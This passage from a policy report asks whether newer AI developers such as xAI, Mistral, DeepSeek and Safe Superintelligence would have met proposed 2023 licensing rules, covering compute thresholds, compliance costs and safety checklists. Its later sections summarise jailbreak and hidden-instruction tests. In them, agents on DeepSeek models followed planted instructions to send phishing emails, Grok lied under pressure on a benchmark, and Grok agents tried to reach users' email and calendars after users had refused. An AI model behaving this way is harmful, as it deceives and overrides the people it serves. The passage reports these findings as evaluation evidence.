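This result is more robust than the others, because Grok-3 would still be over the threshold if Epoch's estimate were four times too high. xAI also said that it trained Grok-2 with more compute than GPT-4, and Grok-3 with about 15 times as much as Grok-2. Even at the bottom of Epoch's range for GPT-4, that would put Grok-3 above about 1.2 × 10^26. This comparison relies on xAI's word, and the company had commercial reasons to make its model sound large, but the size of the Memphis data centre is a different kind of evidence.

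On the public record, a newcomer would have been the first company to need a licence under a 10^26 threshold, ahead of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But an incumbent might have started a run of that size earlier and released the model later, or never. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out in the same month as Grok-3, is 6.4 × 10^25, so the model would cross the threshold if the true figure were about 1.6 times higher.

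A threshold of 10^25 would have required both companies to apply earlier. Mistral released Mistral Large in February 2024, so training must have started in late 2023 or early in 2024, when the company was less than a year old. xAI would have applied for Grok-2 in the first half of 2024. Their earliest models would still have needed no licence. Grok-1 is not on Epoch's list of models above 10^25. Mistral 7B could not have come close to the threshold, because a model with 7 billion parameters would need well over 200 trillion tokens to reach it. Caputo cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens for the world's total supply.

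Either way, the companies would have had some time to build and sell small models before they needed a licence. With a threshold of 10^26, xAI would have had about 18 months, and Mistral would have had until at least mid-2025.

### Rules based on capability

A compute threshold can miss capable models, as DeepSeek's V3 shows. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. DeepSeek reported 88.5 per cent for V3, which it trained with less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. If a licence had covered models like GPT-4, as the senators proposed, V3 would have needed one whether a regulator set the compute threshold at 10^25, 10^26 or any other figure.

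The same test would have covered Grok-2, for which xAI reported 87.5 per cent. Whether it would have covered Mistral's models depends on what "like GPT-4" means, since Mistral Large scored 81.2 per cent and Mistral Large 2 scored 84. Scores on the benchmark are also open to some argument, since one commenter in the online discussion *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* noted that careful prompting and corrections for faulty questions had raised GPT-4's own score to 89.

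DeepSeek's efficiency also caused Epoch's indirect method to overestimate the compute used to train DeepSeek-V2. When a developer publishes too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute and reads off the compute that matches the model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. On models whose compute Epoch already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2 because the model scored like one trained with that much compute, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

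A regulator could keep the compute threshold and adjust it for such gains. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted the Blumenthal-Hawley framework made law, recommended this in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (October 2023). It argued that what matters is the capability a developer gets out of its computations, and pointed to "effective compute", a measure Anthropic was already using. At the rate of progress that Goldstein and Salib cite, the compute needed halves every eight months, so each operation used for V3 would have been worth about six used for GPT-4. V3's effective compute, measured in the operations of March 2023, would then be 2.0 × 10^25, almost the same as GPT-4's.

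So DeepSeek would have needed a licence at a threshold of 10^25 in effective compute, but not at 10^26. With the same adjustment, Grok-2 comes out at about 1.3 × 10^26, so xAI would have had to apply some months sooner than it would have for Grok-3. But the adjustment uses an average rate for the whole industry, so the regulator would underestimate how much a developer with an unusually good method, such as DeepSeek, gets from its compute.

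The Center's own criteria were much broader. It wanted to require a licence for any system that crossed any one of several thresholds. When the group introduced itself in 2023, one threshold was a score of 70 per cent on MMLU. A representative explained that they had set it just above the 68.9 per cent scored by Llama 2, the best open model at the time, because anyone who wanted a weaker model could use Llama 2 instead. Commenters on the proposal also discussed limits of 1 trillion training tokens, 80 billion parameters and $10 million in training costs.

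Almost every entrant would have crossed one of these lines in its first year:

- xAI reported 73 per cent on MMLU for Grok-1 in November 2023, and the model had 314 billion parameters.
- 01.AI's Yi-34B, from the same month, scored 76 per cent.
- DeepSeek trained its first large language model, also from that November, on 2 trillion tokens.
- Mistral's Mixtral, released in December, scored just over 70 per cent.

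One commenter objected that the token limit alone would cover nearly every language model of the previous six months. The representative agreed that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but wanted a definition wide enough to give the licensing authority power over any model that might. The group's October paper proposed a fast-track exemption for systems that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, though its examples were specialised products such as fraud detection. The Center later drafted a model bill (reviewed in *RTFB*, Zvi 2024). The bill's "medium-concern" tier started at 10^24 FLOP, low enough to include V3 and Kimi K2.

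A threshold fixed at the level of 2023 would at first cover only the leading models, but as models improve it would also cover those behind the leaders. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI": the most advanced models at any given time, and any model above a set level of risk. Inkling is far stronger than GPT-4, so a fixed capability rule would apply to it. A rule covering only the most advanced models might not have, because Thinking Machines describes Inkling's ability to act autonomously and to deceive as "materially below frontier capabilities". Inkling also scored 77.6 per cent on a test of fixing faults in real software, against 95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

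Capability rules also take effect late in development. DeepSeek would have had to pay to train V3 before knowing for certain that it needed a deployment licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that if dangerous abilities trigger the law, a developer has a reason not to look for them.

One way to limit these problems is to use compute as a first filter and capability as a second. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* describes the European Union's version, which presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk" and lets the European Commission designate a smaller model if it is equally capable. Officials with that power could have decided that V3 needed a licence. Caputo doubts that they would use the power widely, because they would first have to notice the model and find the staff to assess it. V3 would have been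 an easy case, since DeepSeek published the benchmark scores itself.

### What reasoning training does to a threshold

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, further weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in the same subjects.

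DeepSeek did something similar with R1, released in January 2025, which it made by adding reinforcement learning to V3. DeepSeek later put the cost of this extra training at about $294,000, roughly 5 per cent of what it had reported for V3. Epoch therefore counts V3 and R1 as one model, with a combined total of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 performed close to o1 at mathematics and programming, but the extra training brought DeepSeek hardly any nearer to a compute threshold.

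The training total also leaves out the compute a reasoning model uses when someone runs it, even though such a model usually does better when it has longer to reason. Caputo argues that the European law, which counts the "cumulative" compute used in training, would need a generous reading to include this compute.

Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold, but they would also have to decide what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the stages after the main run once took about 1 per cent of a model's training compute, and that by mid-2025 observers put the share at 10 to 20 per cent. They list several questions that a law would have to settle:

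- If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier copy, does the lost compute count?
- If another model wrote some of the training data, does the compute for writing it count?
- If a model goes on learning after release, when does training end?

For a model as close to the threshold as Inkling, how the law counts training compute could decide whether it needs a licence. Its main run used only a tenth more than 10^25 FLOP. After that run, Thinking Machines first trained it on material generated by other developers' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and then put most of the remaining compute into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million practice attempts, according to Raschka. If these later stages made up 10 to 20 per cent of the total, Inkling used between 1.2 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it further above the threshold. If the law counted only the main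 run, a slightly shorter run would have kept Inkling below it.

A compute threshold set in 2023 would have applied most reliably to the company with the most chips. xAI's Grok-3 was so far above 10^26 that no method of counting would have brought it under. The change helps companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot, which train smaller models efficiently and then improve them with reinforcement learning.

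### Safe Superintelligence and rules based on the company

Safe Superintelligence had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 26 November 2026, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company. There was a rumour in August that its first model was close, but no release followed. The company has said since its founding that it will have one goal and one product, and will sell nothing before that product is ready. It would therefore not have needed a deployment licence in its first 29 months.

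Safe Superintelligence would have needed a development licence only if it trained a large enough model, and it has not disclosed doing so. It could certainly have afforded to. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of an H100's top speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the $1 billion that the company raised in September 2024 would have paid for seven. It mostly used Google's chips, whose price may have been different, but not by enough to make such a run unaffordable. Only the company and its suppliers know whether it trained a model that large, so the law would have to require the company to report such runs.

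Later American proposals would have left this gap open. A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MIRI, a research institute that wants much stricter controls, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* but points out that it requires no disclosure before a developer trains a model or uses it internally. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a 2026 discussion draft in Congress covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would therefore not cover a company that has no sales because it has no product.

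Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law apply to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. This approach helps in a case like this one because a company cannot avoid the rule by keeping its work private. They also want the rules to cover internal use and the theft of research secrets.

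Safe Superintelligence might well have met the test by 2026. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts the company's funding to date at about $8 billion and its staff at roughly 50. Fifty salaries, even very high ones, are unlikely to total $1 billion a year, so whether it met the test depends on how much computing power it buys. Its agreement with Nvidia is meant to increase that tenfold within 12 months, and planned spending counts under the sample text.

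xAI would have qualified in 2024 if buying chips counts as research spending, since the first phase of Memphis alone came to about $3 billion. Mistral would not have qualified that year, because by June it had raised only about €1.1 billion in its whole existence. Thinking Machines had enough money to cross the line from July 2025, though its actual spending is private.

DeepSeek would probably have escaped this rule as well. High-Flyer's cluster cost $150 million, so DeepSeek would have had to spend more than five times that on research, staff and newer chips for its spending to reach $1 billion in 2024. A law that covered both DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence would have needed two tests, one for what a released model can do and another for what a company spends before it releases anything.

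## Could the entrants have paid for compliance?

Most entrants could have afforded the testing, outside audits and paperwork, which would have cost perhaps $1 million to $8 million per model. Protecting the model weights from theft could have cost far more, depending on how capable an attacker the regulator wanted developers to stop. A total bill of $50 million would have taken almost half of Mistral's first funding round, but less than 1 per cent of what xAI had raised before it trained Grok-3.

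### Testing, audits and paperwork

In December 2023, as negotiations over the European Union's AI Act were ending, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest rules then under consideration for general-purpose models. These rules came from the European Parliament's draft and were close to the standards in the 2023 licensing proposals. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted stricter binding rules, so it had a reason to find the costs small.

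| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | about €483,000 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €0.8 million | about €1.0 million | about €1.4 million |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

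The internal evaluation of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP takes five extra employees three months, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. Two of them test the model for dangerous behaviour and are each paid €424,906 a year, the highest salary that The Future Society found in Anthropic's job advertisements. Outside experts charge $3,000 a day. The chance that a model fails its first external evaluation and needs a second rises from 10 per cent at 10^24 FLOP to 90 per cent at 10^26.

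These salaries and failure rates are cautious, but the percentages understate the burden on a start-up. The Future Society divides the cost of compliance by the cost of buying all the chips and employing the staff for a year, which comes to €234 million at 10^25 FLOP. A company that rented chips at $2 an hour could do a run of that size for about $14 million, and compliance would add 7 to 8 per cent to that. The Future Society also assumes that the developer already has a testing team, and adds the five employees to it. Safe Superintelligence had ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion, so hiring five more would have increased its staff by half.

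Compliance estimates are "notoriously unreliable", according to *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Its author asked chatbots to act as the compliance officer at a company subject to a Californian rule on privacy risk assessments. Two estimated 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, compared with the official estimate of 120. Chatbot estimates are also weak evidence, but they give some idea of the possible error. If The Future Society's highest total were five times too low, the true figure would be about €7 million, or nearly $8 million.

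Some estimates put compliance at a much higher percentage of cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating compliance, quotes one estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither estimate is about frontier models. At the same rental price, Grok-3's training run would have cost about $640 million, 17 per cent of which is $109 million. But nothing suggests that the cost of testing and documentation rises in proportion to the number of chips.

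### Application fees

In 2024 the FDA charged just over $4 million to review a new drug application that relied on clinical data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges by the hour, and its rate that year was a little over $300. *Certified Safe* reports that company fees covered $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety.

In both industries, the fee is small compared with the cost of producing the evidence. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for design approval. That work includes engineering it would have needed anyway. AI developers have no equivalent of a ten-year clinical trial, so a fee like the FDA's could easily have cost them more than the evaluations.

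### Security for model weights

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five levels of security by which attackers they could stop from stealing a model. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, Level 3 keeps out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Level 5 keeps out the most capable states, even when the theft is their top priority. In *Security*, a 2025 talk to policymakers and researchers, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing Level 2 and moving towards Level 3, that a few might have started on Level 4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart helps lead an industry task force on Level 5 and based the guess on private conversations with the companies.

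Level 5 is out of reach for any private company on its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for a network with no outside connections, buildings that follow the American intelligence agencies' rules for secret material, and chips with protections that current commercial products lack and that take years to develop. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the government to start a programme on this, says that full-scale facilities would cost "tens of billions" and should belong to the government. A licence requiring Level 5 in 2024 would have stopped OpenAI and Google as well as Mistral.

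A regulator would more plausibly have asked for Level 3 or 4. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a mandatory scheme with tiers based on training compute. Developers of models between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP would have to meet a baseline roughly equal to Level 3 and undergo a yearly audit. Above 10^26, they would also have to show that they could defend against states, and government hackers would test them. Mistral Large would have been in the middle tier and Grok-3 in the top one. The authors work at RAND and used gifts from Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the research on AI risk, but they acknowledge that this option would cost industry the most of the four they consider.

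Wages give a rough estimate of the baseline's cost. At the top salary in The Future Society's estimate, about $460,000, a team of 85 security specialists would cost $39 million a year. A well-run company would employ some of these people even if no licence were required, to protect its model weights, its most valuable property. How many is hard to guess, because developers' commitments vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some have committed to defending against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security.

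### Three possible bills

The totals below are assumptions.

| Part of the bill | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | $0.5 million | $3 million | $30 million |
| Outside audit | $0.1 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| Compliance staff and documentation | $0.4 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| Application fee | $4 million | $4 million | $30 million |
| Extra security | None | $39 million | $400 million |
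| Total | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |

The low bill uses The Future Society's costs for a model at 10^25 FLOP, adds the drug fee, and assumes the company's existing security is good enough. The middle bill multiplies the costs at 10^26 FLOP by five and includes the cost of the 85 specialists for a year. The high bill is for a regulator that requires ten times as much testing, auditing and paperwork, as well as a specially protected data centre. The fee in the high bill would pay for nearly 100,000 hours of officials' time at the nuclear rate, and the security budget equals about 13 per cent of the price of the chips in the first phase of xAI's Memphis data centre.

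The next table divides each compliance cost by the money each company had raised. The companies had already spent some of that money, so compliance would have taken a somewhat larger share of what they had left.

| Company and date | Raised so far | $5 million bill | $50 million bill | $500 million bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, first round, June 2023 | $113 million | 4% | 44% | 442% |
| Mistral, before Mistral Large, December 2023 | about $530 million | 1% | 9% | 94% |
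| xAI, first disclosed sale of shares, December 2023 | $135 million | 4% | 37% | 370% |
| xAI, before Grok-3, summer 2024 | $6.1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| Safe Superintelligence, first round, September 2024 | $1 billion | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Thinking Machines, first round, July 2025 | $2 billion | 0.3% | 3% | 25% |

The low compliance cost would have stopped none of the entrants. The high one would have stopped Mistral, and it would have used up half of Safe Superintelligence's first funding round if the company had trained a covered model before raising more. xAI could have paid even the high cost out of its May 2024 round.

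The timing of the middle bill, $50 million, would have mattered for Mistral. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Mistral would have needed permission to train Mistral Large around the turn of 2024, and its second funding round closed in December 2023. If the bill had come due before that round, it would have been 44 per cent of everything Mistral had raised, compared with 9 per cent a few weeks later. Mistral would also have had to pay the security wages every year.

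xAI's position would also have been weaker at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP than at 10^26. It might have had to apply for Grok-2 before the $6 billion arrived in May 2024, when $50 million was 37 per cent of the money it had disclosed. Thinking Machines would have been under less pressure, since it had raised at least $2 billion a year before it released Inkling.

Investors in a company's first round would have known that it would have to pay for a licence later. Mistral's first backers would have needed to believe that it could raise enough for both a licence and chips. The size of its second round suggests that this would have been a reasonable bet if the licence cost $50 million. If it cost $500 million, the backers would probably have told the founders to stay below the threshold.

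DeepSeek had no funding rounds to compare the bills with. If a capability rule had covered it, the low bill would nearly have doubled the reported cost of V3's final training run, and the middle bill would have been nine times that cost. The middle bill is a third of what High-Flyer, the fund behind DeepSeek, had spent on its computing cluster. High-Flyer could probably have paid, but a licence would have removed much of DeepSeek's main advantage, its ability to train a strong model cheaply.

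### Fixed costs and Salvador's reply

A small company pays almost as much as a large one to write a security plan or test a model, but it has less money to pay with and fewer products to spread the cost over. In The Future Society's own figures, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the cost of compliance by about 70 per cent, while the investment in the model grows 33-fold. American defence contracting has the same problem. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the rules on classified information and cybersecurity a serious barrier, and that some give up defence work because of them.

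In *Certified Safe*, Salvador accepts that an expensive approval process could keep small firms out, but calls this a "shallow challenge", meaning one that is easy to solve. Few small firms would reach the compute threshold. The regulator could subsidize new entrants with some of its fee income and give them more help with the process.

The first part of the reply fits the period well. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training at 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million and counts fewer than ten developers above 1.5 × 10^25. The only entrant known to have passed 10^26 by mid-2025 was xAI, which was rich. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so a fixed bill of $50 million becomes smaller relative to training costs each year.

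Just behind the frontier, by contrast, compliance would become more expensive relative to training, as Salvador points out elsewhere in the same report. In 2024, a model with the capabilities implied by 10^26 FLOP cost more than $150 million to train. Salvador cites a projection that this cost will fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. If the regulator lowered its compute threshold to keep covering such models, even the lower estimate of the compliance cost would be five times the cost of training one in 2028. Salvador suggests lighter requirements for less risky models, or a higher threshold, but acknowledges that separating safe models from dangerous ones is a deep challenge. The regulator would have to solve that problem before it could easily spare entrants the cost of compliance.

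Subsidies would be difficult to fund from fees because a frontier regulator might have only ten developers to charge. The FDA can collect $2.4 billion because it oversees about 30,000 products, an average of $80,000 each. To pay one AI entrant's $50 million compliance bill, the other nine developers would have to contribute about $5.6 million each, and for a $500 million bill, about $56 million each. OpenAI could afford either amount, but it would be paying for a competitor to enter its market, which would give it a strong reason to lobby against the subsidy.

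General taxation could also help pay for compliance. The US Department of Energy agreed to contribute more than $200 million to NuScale's design and licensing work. A government could also reduce the bill by exempting small companies. The FDA waives the fee for a company's first application if it has fewer than 500 employees. Safe Superintelligence would pass that test even with $1 billion in the bank, so an AI regulator would do better to base the exemption on how much money a company has.

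Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not require a licence. Under either law, a frontier developer counts as "large" only if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A company preparing its first big model would seldom have that much. Exempting such a company from paperwork or fees does little harm, but exempting it from security requirements would leave a dangerous model easier to steal.

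### What a subsidy for security can buy

Some parts of security are easy to subsidise. Mitch and colleagues note that government hackers already test the networks of American defence contractors for free, and that small contractors can get free advice and compliance training. The same services would have cut some of an entrant's audit and security costs. Thiergart suggests direct funding, and cheaper electricity for companies that reach a given level of security.

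A grant can pay for guards and locked rooms, but it does less to make up for the time that security takes from researchers. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* argues that Level 5 would be a heavy burden mainly because it would slow development, and that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive. Lower levels also slow researchers, though less, because they have to wait for permission to copy a file or run new code on the machines that hold the weights. For xAI, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI, this delay might have mattered more than any of the three bills.

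Entrants that rented their chips, as Mistral did, also could not have rebuilt the data centre, because it belonged to someone else. Chipmakers are hard to influence too. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to negotiate security features while a chip is still being designed, which is easier for a company that buys 100,000 chips than for a smaller customer.

Renting could also be the cheapest solution. A cloud company could secure one data centre, have the regulator approve it, and divide the cost among its tenants. The US government already approves cloud services in this way for its agencies, and some frontier developers work inside approved services. If a $400 million facility served eight developers, each would pay $50 million, which Mistral could have afforded after its second round. The tenants would still have to vet their own staff and protect their laptops.

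For developers of open-weight models, much of this spending would have been useful only until release. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines published the weights of their main models, after which anyone could download them. Guarding the weights before then would have been worthwhile only because the regulator might have refused to let the company publish them.

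## Would the entrants have met the safety standards?

On the public evidence, no entrant met all of the 2023 standards when it released its first large model, and none clearly meets them in late 2026. Most could probably have passed a moderate version of the standards after some months of work, because they mainly lacked tests, written rules and outside reviewers. A regulator that demanded proof of safety would have had to refuse OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well.

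### A checklist from the 2023 proposals

The 2023 proposals and Salvador's certification scheme overlap enough to give six requirements:

- Risk assessment before training: the developer works out what the planned model might be able to do, and prepares for it.
- Capability tests: it measures whether the finished model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or attack a computer network.
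- Weight security: it protects the weights from theft.
- Incident records: it logs safety failures and reports the serious ones.
- Outside scrutiny: independent experts examine the model before release.
- Safety framework: it publishes a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

The table scores each company at the release of its first large model and again in late 2026, with OpenAI for comparison. "Yes" means there is public evidence that the company met the requirement, "Part" that it did so late or incompletely, "No" that the evidence suggests it did not, and "Unknown" that there is no public evidence. A framework counts only if it is public, so a company with no known framework gets a "No".

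| Company and date | Risk assessment before training | Capability tests | Weight security | Incident records | Outside scrutiny | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, February 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Mistral, late 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
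| DeepSeek, late 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Part | No |
| xAI, February 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Part |
| xAI, late 2026 | Unknown | Part | Unknown | Part | Unknown | Part |
| Thinking Machines, July 2026 and late 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Safe Superintelligence, late 2026 (no model yet) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
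| OpenAI, March 2023 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Part | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Part | Yes | Yes |

Of the 48 entries for the entrants, 35 are "Unknown". Some of these companies may have done the work and kept it private, but a licence would have required them to report whether they had done it.

Mistral gets a "No" for security because the weights of one of its earlier models appeared online in January 2024, a month before it released Mistral Large. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked them. To prevent a leak like this, a security standard would have had to cover Mistral's customers too.

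Thinking Machines received the only "Yes" among the entrants, for a model card that assessed how well Inkling can act autonomously and deceive. Neither Thinking Machines nor Safe Superintelligence is known to have published a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence says its whole purpose is to build a safe system, but it has published nothing that an outsider could check.

OpenAI's first row shows how little was standard practice when the senators met. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to make it misbehave, and spent about six months on testing and adjustments. OpenAI had no safety framework at the time. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A hacker also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until the New York Times reported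 it more than a year later. Anderljung and colleagues counted risk assessment before training among the practices that were still "nascent" and needed more development.

### How outside reviewers graded them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field, and the overall score is the average across domains (from 4 for an A to 0 for an F).

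| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

xAI and DeepSeek had scored higher six months earlier, at 1.17 and 1.02 in the Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025).

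A licensing body would not have used all 37 indicators. Companies gain credit, for instance, for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and for answering the institute's own survey, which xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not do. But removing those indicators would hardly help those three companies, because their grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are about as bad as their overall scores.

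A more serious weakness of the index as a guide to licensing is that it relies on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one, and it did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely discuss it. DeepSeek's F therefore mostly shows that the company publishes little. Chinese law already requires DeepSeek to complete a security assessment before it offers a model to the public, so the company is used to dealing with a regulator, but no binding Chinese rule covers the extreme risks that the 2023 proposals were about.

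### What they promised in Seoul

Some entrants had promised to meet part of the checklist. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and Mistral, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more, including 01.AI, signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that set the point at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that point. DeepSeek did not sign, although it joined a looser set of pledges by Chinese companies in December 2024.

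By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to the evaluation group METR. Mistral was not among them, and the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from it in mid-2026. Mistral may have written one for European regulators, whose code of practice it has signed. xAI nominally met the deadline by posting an eight-page draft on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it did not cover Grok-3, which came out a week later. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took six months.

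Mistral broke a public promise and suffered no obvious penalty. Under a licensing regime, it could not have sold its next large model without a framework.

### xAI and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without the customary report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this in public, and one called it reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published the results on 20 August, six weeks after release, together with the final version of its framework.

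xAI's framework includes numerical limits, which many others lack. For example, xAI will deploy a model only if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they otherwise indicate are false. Grok 4 lied in 43 per cent of cases. xAI published the limit and the result on the same day, so outsiders cannot know whether it chose the limit before seeing the result. In any case, a limit of 50 per cent is so loose that a regulator would have been unlikely to adopt it.

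The framework also says that xAI's security could stop a determined thief who does not work for a government, which would put it at about Level 3 on RAND's scale. xAI has published nothing to support this. In 2025, an outside researcher found that an xAI employee had accidentally left a key to some of the company's private models on a public website for two months. The key let people use the models but not copy their weights. Still, leaving it there so long is a sign of poor monitoring.

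Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found some of the framework's thresholds useful, but objected that it does not specify who decides whether a model can be released or which body checks that decision. The tests also had large gaps, including no data on whether the models could speed up AI research. The reviewers found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

Grok's public failures also raise doubt about whether xAI controls its product after release. In May 2025 Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. xAI blamed an employee for changing the model's standing instructions without permission, and promised to review such changes and monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later, after another change to the instructions, Grok praised Hitler. Around the new year of 2026, users had Grok undress people in photographs,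 including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

None of this is the kind of catastrophe that licensing was supposed to prevent. Testing Grok's weights before release would not have caught the first two failures, because xAI caused them later by changing Grok's instructions. But they would have mattered under the standard that requires a developer to monitor a model after release. A regulator that had seen the promise of May 2025 fail by July could have demanded an inspection or suspended the licence. The problems have also continued. In November 2026, *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reported on three studies of Grok's security and privacy. Among other things, the studies found a flaw that let attackers take over servers,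 and agents that tried to reach users' email and calendars after the users had refused.

### DeepSeek under test

Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, outsiders have tested them without its help. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, ran three of them on its own servers and compared them with four American models. With a common "jailbreak", a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow them, for example by sending phishing emails.

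The Commerce Department presented these results as a reason to buy American, so it had an interest in showing a large gap. But DeepSeek also did badly in an earlier test by the network company Cisco. In January 2025 Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, which blocked none of them. The same attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 and 86 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-4o, against 26 per cent on an early version of o1. A regulator that required models to resist half of such attacks would have refused both R1 and GPT-4o.

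Both tests measured how readily the models refuse, not how much damage they could do. CAISI's results on potential damage were better for DeepSeek, since its best model was well behind the best American one at software and hacking tasks. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, rating the model's own safety about equal to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek gets its "Part" for outside scrutiny because of the peer review, though it came eight months after R1's release.

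### Gray Swan's tracker

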